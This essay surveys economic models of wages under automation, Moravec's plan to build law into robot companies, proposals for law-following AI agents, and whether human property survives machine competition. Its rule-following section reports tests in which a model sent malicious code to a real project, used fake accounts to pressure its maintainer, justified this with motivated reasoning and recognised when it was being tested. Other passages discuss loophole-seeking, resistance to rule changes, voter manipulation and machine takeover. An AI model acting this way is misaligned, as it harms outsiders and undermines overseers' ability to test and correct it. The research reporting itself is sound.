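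Hanson replied that he had not said this. His results were equally consistent with humans consuming everything and with humans getting only as much per head as the machines. In his numerical case, after ten years, humans have 78 times their original income per head if they receive all the income, and 3 percent of their original income per head if they share equally with the machines.

Hanson was right that his model does not determine how income is divided, and Lorrey was right that humans who own the machines could be very rich. But Lorrey's example doesn't show that human wages would hold up. The wages that fall in Hanson's model are what employers will pay for the work, whoever receives the money. If a machine can do a $30,000-a-year job for $1,000, employers won't keep paying a human $30,000, even if the machine is a slave. Lorrey's human managers keep their pay only if machines can't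 manage.

### Why later models disagree about wages

In 2024, Korinek and Suh described wages as depending on a race between automation and the building of machines, with wages falling when automation gets ahead. Suppose there are nine machines for every worker, each as good as a person at the tasks it can do. Until machines can do 90 percent of all tasks, people are scarce in the remaining tasks and earn more than a machine. Past 90 percent, there are more people than those tasks need, so some have to compete with machines, and everyone's pay drops to what a machine earns. With 19 machines for every worker, this doesn't happen until machines can do 95 percent of tasks.

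In one simulation of full automation within twenty years, wages rise a little at first and then collapse before the process is complete. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three, and output then grows by 18 percent a year. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks and then make slow progress on the rest. Wages also collapse, but recover from about the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make human labor scarce again.

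After full automation, wages in these simulations stay at a low level instead of halving repeatedly, because the machines don't keep getting cheaper as Hanson's do. Trammell, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this level is arbitrary. Korinek and Suh had fitted their equation to the present economy, then changed one of its two numbers to the value for full automation while holding the other fixed. They could just as reasonably have held a different combination of the two fixed, and wages could then have ended up at almost any level. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for their choice, and the later version of Trammell and Korinek's review makes the same point.

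Trammell writes that in nearly all economic models, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labor's share of it. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is larger. He illustrates this with three simple equations, and the table shows the results of each when machines per worker increase from 100 to 10,000.

| Assumptions | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do everything but differ slightly from people, and doubling both doubles output | 9 times as high | Falls from 9% to 1% |
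| Machines are identical to people, and doubling both doubles output | Unchanged | Falls from 1% to 0.01% |
| Machines are identical to people, and doubling both less than doubles output | A tenth | Falls from 0.5% to 0.005% |

Trammell argues that if a robot can do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the owners of power plants will be able to charge a lot for that kilowatt-hour. This answers the common argument that nobody will hire people at a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for the price of the electricity. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population. Once there are enough tools and buildings for the larger population, everyone earns what they did before.

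The comparison fails if the country can't get more of something that production needs, such as land. In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett imagines adding an identical second Earth, which would double total output. But if the number of workers and machines doubles on one Earth, each worker and machine has half as much land, so output less than doubles, as in the last row of the table. Barnett thinks new technology could outweigh this for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Eventually computers and farms would compete for the same land, and food could cost more than a person can earn.

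Some people reply that humans will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, meaning work in which they are least far behind. Barnett argues that this guarantees them work but not a living wage. Suppose a machine can bake 100 loaves or 50 cakes a day, while a person can bake one loaf or one cake. A cake sells for two loaves, so she does better to bake a cake and trade it. But if she needs four loaves a day to live, she will still starve.

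Land probably doesn't have much effect yet. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources receive less than 5 percent of output, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. Hanson's three shares add up to 0.77, so his numerical case in effect gives the missing inputs the other 23 percent. Even a 5 percent share pushes wages toward zero in the long run if machines are identical to people and only the machines improve. If technology makes people more productive at the same rate as machines, wages stay the same.

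Restrepo reaches a more cheerful conclusion by assuming that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A group of people could then move away and work together without AI, producing as much as they did before. Workers who stay must therefore earn at least that much on average. The argument applies to total wages, so individual workers could still earn less. Restrepo accepts that it fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the group without AI would have to compete for them.

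Wages can also fall when there is plenty of land. A bakery owner with $100,000 to invest can buy a better oven for her baker or a robot that bakes alone. If robots keep improving and ovens don't, she buys robots, and the baker gets less done with his old oven. Trammell and Korinek call this *labor depletion*. In their example, when equipment accounts for a third of the output people produce with it, wages rise only if human productivity grows more than half as fast as robot productivity.

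Hanson's model includes something similar, because machine workers get cheaper every year while factories and other tools do not. In one of Trammell's equations, where land is not scarce, a 32-fold fall in the price of machine workers would reduce wages to about 31 percent of their old level if equipment earned a third of output and nothing else changed. In Hanson's numerical case, the same fall in price reduces wages to 3 percent. Much of the collapse therefore comes from his combining diminishing returns with a constant interest rate, but wages would still fall a long way without that combination.

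Barnett commented under Trammell's post that the two of them had arrived at almost the same conditions for a fall in wages. Trammell leaves open whether those conditions will hold, while Barnett thinks they probably will in the long run.

### The boom that was due around 2025

Hanson knew that 45 percent growth would sound absurd. To defend it, he cited another of his papers, which extrapolated from past changes in the world's growth rate. Its median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He noted that this was also roughly when cheap computers were expected to match the human brain.

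Output must grow at least 41 percent a year to double in two years. According to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), the world economy grew by an estimated 3.4 percent in 2025. At that rate it would double in about 21 years, slower than in Hanson's case without machine intelligence. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projects growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) attributes some growth to AI, but mainly in countries that supply the technology.

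A median prediction allows an even chance of a later date, so a delay of a few years would be only weak evidence against it. The larger problem with the method is that it assumes the next change in growth will resemble the earlier ones, of which there were only two or three. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treated history as a series of periods, each with its own constant growth rate. In the May 2000 revision, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, grew far faster under farming, and was on its way to doubling every 6.3 years under industry.

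Hanson's estimates changed a lot in two years. In the 2000 revision, his preferred version had the economy doubling every one to three weeks after the next change, instead of every one to two years. The possible dates for that change ran from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier period he used as a guide. When he used only data up to 1900, the estimated growth rate for industry hardly changed, but the date when industry became dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concluded that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. So far the growth rate for industry looks wrong too, since doubling every 6.3 years would require growth of more than 11 percent a year.

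The failed forecast doesn't refute the wage model, which doesn't predict when machine intelligence will arrive. In that model, computers have little effect on growth until they do a large share of the jobs, so growth should look ordinary until then. Trammell and Korinek report that the usual signs of an approaching boom were still missing in 2025. Growth was not speeding up, and capital's share of income had risen only modestly. Korinek and colleagues note that the small effects so far could mean either that AI will change the economy little or that the large changes have barely begun.

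Estimates of how much machine labor today's chips could supply differ enormously. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. They also calculate that this capacity has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, it would match the world's roughly 3.7 billion workers in about seven years. Restrepo cites higher estimates of the brain's computing power and a lower one of the world's total computing capacity. By his figures, all the world's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and matching the workforce at the same pace would take 13 to 18 years.

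## Could law keep robot companies obedient?

Dividends or a pension can replace lost wages only if the companies that do the work keep paying. Moravec expected robot companies to be far cleverer than any tax inspector, and to have no human managers whom a court could send to prison. He therefore proposed designing the companies to want to obey the law. In the synopsis of his 1999 book *Robot*, he wrote that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", and that the arrangement would need "diligent maintenance".

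### Property and contracts, but no right to life

Moravec started from existing corporate law. A corporation can own property and make contracts, as a person can, but it has no right to life, because competitors can drive it out of business and a court can dissolve it. Governments can fine a company or restrict what it does. None of these penalties requires a human culprit, so they could still be imposed on a company with no people in it. Only humans would be able to vote, which would be one of the few advantages they had left.

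He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because the slave's inherited needs conflict with the role, but engineers can build a robot that enjoys the role. He pointed to the worker castes of social insects and to mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young.

If penalties were the only restraint, a company could break the law whenever it expected to profit. Suppose a robot company can save $1 million by dumping waste. The fine is $5 million, but inspectors catch only one offender in ten. The expected fine is $500,000, so the company dumps the waste. A larger fine would help, but a company that can predict the inspectors' movements will get caught less often. Moravec kept punishment as a fallback, with "force purchased from other companies" if necessary, but he relied mainly on shaping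 what the companies wanted.

### A clever planner and a simple judge

He took the mechanism from his second-generation robots. He told Platt that these would have separate programs that monitor the robot's actions and generate internal rewards and punishments, which shape "what it likes to do". A robot company would have the same structure on a larger scale. Immensely powerful modules would devise plans and simulate the results, and much simpler modules would score those results as good or bad.

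A simple module can steer a powerful one by supplying the goal. For example, the one-sentence rule that checkmate wins the game directs chess programs that no human can beat.

Moravec wanted the scoring modules to contain an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's fictional robots must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect themselves, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Moravec's version might include all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, and weights to resolve conflicts between them.

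For example, the village's automated industry earns $2,000 a day and owes half in tax, which pays for the pensions. The neighboring village taxes profits at only 10 percent. Suppose the scoring module awards one point for every dollar the company keeps and deducts 5,000 points for tax evasion.

| Plan | Company keeps | Deduction | Score | Village receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the tax | $1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
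| Hide the sales | $2,000 | 5,000 | –3,000 | $0 |
| Pay a sister company next door $2,000 to use a recipe | $1,800 | 0 | 1,800 | $0 |

Unlike fines, built-in law makes hiding the sales score far worse than paying the tax, even if nobody would ever find out. But paying for the recipe moves all the profit next door without breaking any rule, so that option scores best and the villagers lose their pensions.

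Moravec foresaw this kind of problem. He wrote that companies might find "creative interpretations of the laws", and that the rules would need "a period of tuning" to work as intended. The villagers could bar a company from paying a sister company more for a recipe than a stranger would charge.

But the tuning could take a long time. A planner that looks for the highest score will tend to find plans that the scoring module rates too highly, and a cleverer planner will find more of them. When the villagers forbid one such plan, the company moves on to the next. The villagers also have to notice that something is wrong. A missing pension is obvious within a month, but a harmful food additive might take thirty years to show its effects.

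Moravec expected the conditioning programs of second-generation robots to interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately", so manufacturers would test them in simulations before risking a real robot. A body of corporate law would have many more parts that could interact, which is another reason for caution about relying on it to keep robot companies obedient.

The company might also resist the tuning. Closing the recipe loophole would cut its best score from 1,800 to 1,000, so a plan to stop the villagers from closing it would score well unless the rules already forbade it. Moravec thought that properly adjusted laws would produce companies "happy to die to ensure their legality". Such a company would presumably accept a new tax rule, but the villagers need its cooperation before they have finished adjusting the laws.

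### Police companies and Platt's objection

Moravec accepted that accidents, unintended interactions or human malice could still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. *Police clauses* in the built-in law would make the lawful companies suppress it together, by withholding services or by force. In the village, the power company would cut off a rogue bakery's electricity. If the bakery had its own generator, other companies might have to shut it down physically. He suggested the same clauses could help defend the planet against dangers from elsewhere in the solar system.

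This works only if the lawful companies are stronger than the rogue. Nine companies can probably overpower a tenth company of the same size, but not one that owns most of the machines. Moravec therefore added *antitrust clauses*, which would limit collusion and make overgrown companies divide into competitors. The robot companies would split up willingly, unlike companies today, which fight breakups in court for years. The two kinds of clause conflict to some extent, because companies would have to cooperate against a rogue without colluding against their customers.

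In Wired, Platt asked whether robot companies would exploit loopholes, steal from each other and cheat on their taxes. Moravec replied that a malfunction could always produce a rogue, and described the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that Moravec was adding more rules because robots might break the original ones, and that the system still looked unstable.

Moravec agreed that the arrangement was "unstable" and said everything would depend on how people created it. He called crafting the machines and their laws "the most important thing humanity ever does" and expected this work to occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

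A second set of rules can still help if the companies fail independently. Suppose there are twenty equal companies, and each has a 1 percent chance of going rogue in a given year. The chance that most of them go rogue in the same year is less than one in a quadrillion, so the lawful companies would practically always be in the majority. But all twenty have the same laws built in, so if there is a 1 percent chance that those laws contain a serious flaw, there is a 1 percent chance that every company has it, no matter how many companies there are.

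The police clauses might not apply if every company uses the recipe trick and the law permits it, because none of them would then count as a rogue. Moravec's answer to Platt therefore deals with malfunctions much better than with loopholes, which Platt had asked about first.

### Customers who write the laws

Moravec also wanted to limit the powers that companies could sell to people. He thought unaided humans would be fairly harmless in a world where robots served as sentries, detectives, bodyguards and doctors who could rebuild a person from fragments, but humans who bought dangerous robotic technology would not be. So a law that stops companies from contributing directly to mayhem must also stop them from selling customers the means to cause it. This might be difficult to enforce if a customer bought a harmless-looking part from each of ten companies.

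He also acknowledged that companies that manipulated their customers would be "just doing their job", a weakness his clauses do not address. He seems to have thought some of this manipulation would be pleasant. The household robot he described to Platt would explain to its owner why he shouldn't do something he wants to do, "because it loves you".

Moravec discussed the manipulation of people as customers, but the same people vote on the companies' taxes and laws. In the village, the recipe trick raises the company's daily income after tax from $1,000 to $1,800. Persuading the villagers to cut the tax rate from 50 to 10 percent would raise it by the same amount and would be legal. They might believe that the lower rate was good for them.

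A built-in rule against manipulation would have to distinguish it from honest persuasion. The company may be right that a high tax will drive industry away, as Moravec warned, but still present only the arguments that favor it and tailor them to each villager. A simple scoring module may not detect this as manipulation. The villagers are supposed to correct the module's mistakes, but manipulation that it misses affects the judgment they need to do so.

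### The price of becoming a machine

Built-in laws would apply to companies but not to people. Moravec had speculated in an earlier book about replacing every part of a person's body and brain with something better. Someone who did this could become as powerful as a robot company without any built-in laws. He thought banning such transformations would drive them underground and lead to ugly confrontations when others discovered them. But without restrictions, transformed people might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

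As a compromise, people on Earth could improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and residence on Earth. In return, they would receive absolute freedom and a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space. Moravec called such a former human an *Ex*. He used the same word for company divisions stranded in space, where their built-in laws would gradually lose importance.

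Voters might also let the person leave one copy on Earth, psychologically modified to prefer staying. The limit of one is sensible because, if a person could leave a thousand copies, each might claim a pension and a vote.

Hanson hoped to prevent revolts by keeping uploads within ordinary society. Under Moravec's rule, Ann, the uploaded lawyer, would probably have to leave Earth. Leaving would protect her neighbors at first, but she could then grow as powerful as she liked without owing them anything. If she came back, they would depend on the lawful companies to defend them.

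The severance payment gives people a reason to leave openly, but anyone who transforms without being detected keeps the pension, the vote and a home on Earth. The rule would therefore work best for people who already want to go to space.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Legal scholars have recently proposed something similar for *AI agents*, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who hires a team of agents instead of human staff and leaves them to run the business. In practice, such agents are already subject to the law, since one that scrapes websites for market research may violate the sites' terms of use whether or not it is legally a person.

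In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should have to design agents that refuse to break it. They want obedience to the law to be one of an agent's basic drives, much as Moravec wanted it to be one of a company's motives. The agents could have duties without rights, whereas Moravec's companies could at least own property.

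They contrast law-following agents with *AI henchmen*, which are loyal to their owners and break the law whenever doing so helps the owner and they expect to get away with it. This resembles an old distinction in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him, while the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a legal rule as a guide to how they should act. In the earlier example, a henchman would dump the waste because the expected fine is less than the saving, while a law-following agent would refuse without comparing the two.

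O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents won't follow the law by default. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system does what its developer or owner intends, so even an honest owner may get an agent that breaks the law. And if an agent does what its owner intends, a dishonest owner can use it to commit crimes.

They also point out that corporations are already designed to follow the law to some extent. States grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Directors who intentionally make a company break the law violate their duties to it, and courts can bar some offenders from running companies. But many of these safeguards depend on human directors, who have consciences and reputations to protect. In a fully automated company, the built-in law would also have to provide the restraint that now comes from those directors.

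Moravec assumed that simple conditioning modules or sets of axioms would represent the law. Current AI models can read laws as people wrote them and take their purpose into account. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored no higher than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. A judge this capable might detect the recipe trick. But if one model both makes the plan and decides whether it is legal, the company no longer has the separate judge that Moravec relied on.

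The 2025 article's proposal is less ambitious than Moravec's in other ways. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and don't insist on perfect obedience. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government work, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. People who want to use an agent for such work might first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing facilities, which would resemble Moravec's police clause on withholding services.

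More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at the 2025 workshop in Cambridge. The proceedings record a worry that perfectly obedient agents would apply rules more strictly than legislators meant, and note that people already resent perfect enforcement of traffic laws they approve of. Developers would also have to decide how an agent should interpret the law. An agent that followed only the wording of the village's tax law would use the recipe trick, while one that followed the law's purpose would pay the tax.

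Some workshop participants thought blaming AI agents might distract from their developers' responsibility. Others doubted that giving agents duties without rights would work, since a fair trial might require a lawyer, an appeal and the right to raise a defense. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal entities that could serve as models, including one in Spain, and treats technical feasibility as a separate question. A more radical suggestion at the workshop was to give AI agents property rights, so that agents with their own goals would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them.

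### How well do trained-in rules hold?

AI models have differed widely in how well they obey rules in tests. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had twelve models choose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions only stated the requirement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34 percent of the time, much like Holmes's bad man. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obeyed every time in both cases. Pressure from managers also made models break the rule.

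Because people break rules too, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared AI agents with humans on commercial design tasks where both could choose between free and copyrighted images. They picked copyrighted images at similar rates when nobody mentioned copyright. When the instructions told them to respect copyright, the agents still picked copyrighted images substantially more often than the humans did.

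The most serious case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. In one version, they added sixteen pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real and uninvolved, and an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

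Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported this conclusion, which would have let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". Letting the same model plan and judge carries this risk, although a separate judge could also make mistakes. The researchers suggest that training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Tests of single steps would miss this. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures how readily agents break EU law when given harmless requests, does not yet cover tasks with several steps.

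The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios with cybersecurity safeguards off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Moravec's period of tuning would have the same problem if robot companies could recognize a test. Voters might stop adjusting the laws once the companies had learned to pass.

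## Would human property survive competition with machines?

Moravec wanted taxes and built-in law because he thought a market without them would eventually leave people nothing to live on. He explained why in his 1999 book *Robot* with a story about marsupials. Sea once separated South America from North America, and the south had its own marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus of Panama rose and placental mammals arrived from the north. Their bodies and nervous systems worked only slightly better, but in Moravec's account they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reprinted the story with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000).

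In a completely free market, he thought, robots would do the same to people without attacking anyone. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who could no longer afford necessities would die out. He saw "some breathing room" only because governments collect taxes, which could support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

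Paleontologists now think that most of the large marsupial predators had died out before their northern rivals arrived, and that opossums survived and spread as far north as Canada. More importantly, marsupials didn't own their territory, so they gained nothing when a more efficient animal wanted it, whereas people who own land get richer when robot companies bid up its price. Moravec's argument therefore applies first to people who rent. It applies to owners only if they sell their land and spend the money, or if somebody takes the land.

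### The rent on a village plot

Suppose the village's automated industry produces $2,000 worth of goods a day, and a 50 percent tax gives each of the 100 villagers a pension of $10 a day. The village has 200 plots of land. Each villager needs one for a home, food and power, and the robots use the other 100. Rent on all the plots comes to 10 percent of output, or $1 a day per plot, so each villager has $9 a day left for manufactured goods. To keep things simple, a dollar always buys the same amount of those goods.

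The industry then grows, but the village gets no new land. If land still earns 10 percent of output, the rent on each plot rises as fast as output.

| Daily output | Rent on a plot | Left over from a fixed $10 pension | Left over if pensions get half of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1 | $9 | $9 |
| $20,000 | $10 | $0 | $90 |
| $200,000 | $100 | –$90 | $900 |

In the last row, the fixed pension still buys as many chairs as before but only a tenth of a plot. A fixed share of output keeps pace. In Hanson's numerical case, output doubles every 18 months and so grows tenfold in about five years. At the world economy's 2025 growth rate of 3.4 percent, tenfold growth would take almost seventy years, which would give voters enough time to notice the problem and fix it.

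The rule for raising the pension therefore matters more than its starting level. US Social Security, which Moravec wanted to extend, bases a person's first payment on average wages and later raises it with consumer prices. Average wages would be a poor guide if they end up falling as fast as computer prices, as they do in Hanson's growth model. Consumer prices would be a better guide because they include rent and energy.

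The village could also promise everyone a plot and $9 worth of goods. That would cost half of output at the start, 9.5 percent after tenfold growth and about 5.5 percent after hundredfold growth. The cost would never fall below 5 percent, because people would still occupy half of the land and land earns a tenth of output. If land became so scarce that it earned half of output, the plots under people's homes and gardens would earn a quarter of output.

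### People who spend, machines that save

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a scenario in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. According to the summary in the reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, as in Hanson's scenarios, while human owners of capital become very rich. If capital's share of output rises from 40 percent to nearly 100 percent, their income rises to about two and a half times its previous level, even without economic growth.

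Bostrom also warned that if each new person or copy can draw on a common pool, the population will tend to grow until resources limit it. A pension from birth is such a pool, and Moravec's limit of one copy per emigrant would help protect it.

Owners can have more goods every year and still become less able to compete for land. Suppose people own 90 percent of all capital, self-owning machines own the other 10 percent, and all capital returns 50 percent a year. The machines reinvest everything, while people spend 5 percent of their wealth each year. With continuous compounding, the machines' wealth matches people's after about 44 years. After about 103 years, people receive less than 5 percent of all income, which in the village would not cover the rent on their plots even if they spent all of it. Hanson expected something like this in 1994, and told readers who didn't want to be copied to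 get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

But people don't have to spend more as they get richer. Someone with $1 million who never spends over $50,000 a year loses only about a tenth of her share, because at a 50 percent return, $100,000 set aside at the start would pay for all her spending forever. Hanson noted that fast uploads could push up interest rates, which would make saving more attractive to slower people. If uploads think a hundred times as fast as people and double their wealth in what feels to them like ten years, money doubles in about five weeks, and a person spends little on food in that time. Rent is the one expense she can't hold down, because it rises with the economy, so she should buy her plot early.

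When Hanson reviewed a draft of *The Age of Robots* in the mailing list's *Extropians Digest* (1993), he argued that people who diversified their assets need not end up very unequal. Moravec doubted that most people would manage their money so well. He replied in the next issue that Hanson might choose go-getters as friends but couldn't choose his relatives, and that clever investors can also choose badly or be unlucky. He asked how Hanson would reduce the inequality once someone had lost all her savings and could earn almost nothing.

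Taxes address both bad luck and thrifty machines. A pension funded by half of all income keeps that share however much the machines save, provided they pay the tax too. Even with only the 4 percent annual tax from Korinek and Lockwood's 2026 model, the machines in the example above would take about 220 years to catch up instead of 44.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) raises the further problem that people may own the wrong kinds of capital. During the industrial revolution, factory owners started with far less wealth than the landed families but soon overtook them, because factories earned higher returns and were much easier to expand. In less than forty years, a £1,000 workshop that grows by 15 percent a year overtakes a £100,000 estate that grows by 2 percent. AI could create new kinds of capital that outgrow today's in the same way. This is a good reason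 not to hold only land or old companies, but the argument is weaker for people who keep investing in the new kinds of capital, as landowners could by buying railway shares.

If saving wins in the long run, we might expect misers to own the world already. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that they don't because the most important resources are people, and nobody can control the next generation, however much of the world they control today. A miser's children may spend what he saved. Christiano considers this a quirk of human biology. Machines that copied their goals into their successors wouldn't have this problem, so they might keep saving for a century, as the example assumes.

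### Orphans in space

Moravec expected the worst competition to come from space. A robot company on Earth would need huge research projects to keep attracting customers, but would pay high taxes on any large, dangerous facility, so it could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid instead. The robots there, which don't need air, could use sunlight and local minerals to build a laboratory of almost any size and radio new product designs home.

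While its parent company survives, the laboratory works for human customers under the laws built into it. If the parent fails, nobody supervises the laboratory, but it can still repair and redesign itself. It has then become an Ex, which Moravec described to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Laws about humans and taxes would rarely apply on an asteroid, and they would fade as the Ex rebuilt itself without voters to direct it.

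A bankruptcy alone wouldn't normally produce an Ex. When a company fails today, its creditors take over its valuable assets, which would include a working laboratory on an asteroid. Another company would buy the laboratory and send it new orders. Moravec's story therefore works only if nobody can reach the laboratory or it doesn't follow its new owner's orders. But former humans could also become Exes by taking their severance payment, so better bankruptcy law wouldn't prevent the competition.

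Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes how such companies might keep growing with no people to sell to. Algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other algorithm-run companies. The companies dig mines, build factories and perhaps go into space, and the economy shows all the usual signs of growth although nobody benefits. On Moravec's Earth, a company has to please human customers to earn the money for its taxes, whereas an Ex needs only other Exes to trade with.

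Even slightly faster growth would eventually put Earth at the Exes' mercy. If the Exes started with one millionth of Earth's wealth and grew by 40 percent a year, while taxed companies on Earth grew by 20 percent, the Exes would overtake Earth in about ninety years. Moravec thought an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbors would probably be "eaten", meaning others would reorganize its matter and useful ideas for their own purposes. He thought this might become the usual fate of humans who stayed on Earth too long before leaving. Some might escape beyond the solar system, and others might negotiate good terms for being absorbed.

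In his review, Hanson objected that space and Earth are not different enough to have such different politics. If people are strong enough to impose taxes and built-in law on Earth, he asked, why wouldn't they do so throughout the solar system? And if competition dooms slow-growing welfare states in space, why would one survive on Earth? He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had set one on Earth and the other in space.

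Moravec largely conceded the point. He replied that in the easiest future, "the robots simply take over as soon as they can". He said his plan would delay this somewhat in one unusual place, and could defend the planet only "temporarily". He then posted part of the next chapter, in which the Exes turn all the matter they reach into computers, and the robots defending Earth are "helpless against a wave that subverts their very substance".

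The chapter also suggests how high the price of matter could go. Moravec cites a theoretical limit on the information that matter can hold, which is about 10⁴⁵ bits for a human body. He estimates that a simulated person with some surroundings would need 10¹⁸ bits. Nobody knows how to get anywhere near the limit, but at that limit the matter in one body could run a billion billion billion simulated people, and an Ex might value it accordingly.

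Moravec drew a happier conclusion from the same figures. Everyone alive in 1993 would fit into 10²⁸ bits, so the Exes could preserve humanity as a simulation with almost none of their resources. He told Platt that they would probably want to, out of interest in their own past. He did not consider this a demise, because he saw the robots as humanity's children. But human property would hardly survive this way, since the simulated villagers would own their plots only for as long as the Ex running the simulation chose to continue it.

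### Short people and tall people

Hanson thought people worried too much about being robbed by machines. His 1994 essay considers whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's capital. He compares this to the possibility that today's children will refuse to repay their student loans or pay for Social Security, or that short people will kill all the tall people tonight. Many groups could take over by force if their members coordinated, but they rarely do. In his example, short people hold back because they have tall friends and because they know that blond people might be next and that nobody can tell where the killing would end.

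He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or masters and slaves. He therefore warned against banishing uploads to space or the sea, and added in a footnote that a similar argument applies to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. Moravec's rule for Exes would banish them from Earth, leaving the most powerful beings with no friends, debts or property there to protect.

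Integration doesn't always protect property, however. German Jews were among the most integrated minorities in Europe, and after 1933 the German state took their property while its courts went on enforcing contracts between other Germans. Most of those other Germans had little reason to think they would be next. Fear of being next restrains short people only if there is no obvious place for the seizures to stop, and the difference between humans and machines would be a very obvious one. Uploads, which would have human memories and perhaps living relatives, might blur that difference, but AI programs would not.

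Hanson returned to the subject fifteen years later in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below people in status. Experts at a workshop that week accepted powerful robots but thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson compared the question to choosing where to retire abroad. He argued that a sensible person would look for friends, low prices and little crime rather than study surveys of the locals' values, because she would mainly need them to respect her property.

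Hanson thought the same would apply once robots were vastly more capable than people. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world. Moravec's companies obey the law because engineers have made them want to, whereas Hanson's robots could obey it because, like most companies now, they need courts and contracts to deal with one another.

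One reader replied that obeying the law is itself a value, so engineers who can build it in might as well build in others. Another argued that law protects the weak only if it prevents anyone from gaining centralized power. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects instead that trading with machines is a poor substitute for machines that want people to be happy. If the village produces $200,000 a day and people own 5 percent of everything, their property gives them $10,000, but they can have all $200,000 if what the machines want most is to please them.

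Hanson argued that values are much harder to secure than contracts. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and all the systems those went on to build, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that trying to prove this would require very strict controls. He preferred contracts in which the older generation pays the younger to preserve particular loyalties, as people have often done before. A reader pointed out that property is only a social convention, so the machines would have to keep honoring it after they no longer needed the people who invented it.

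### War between equals

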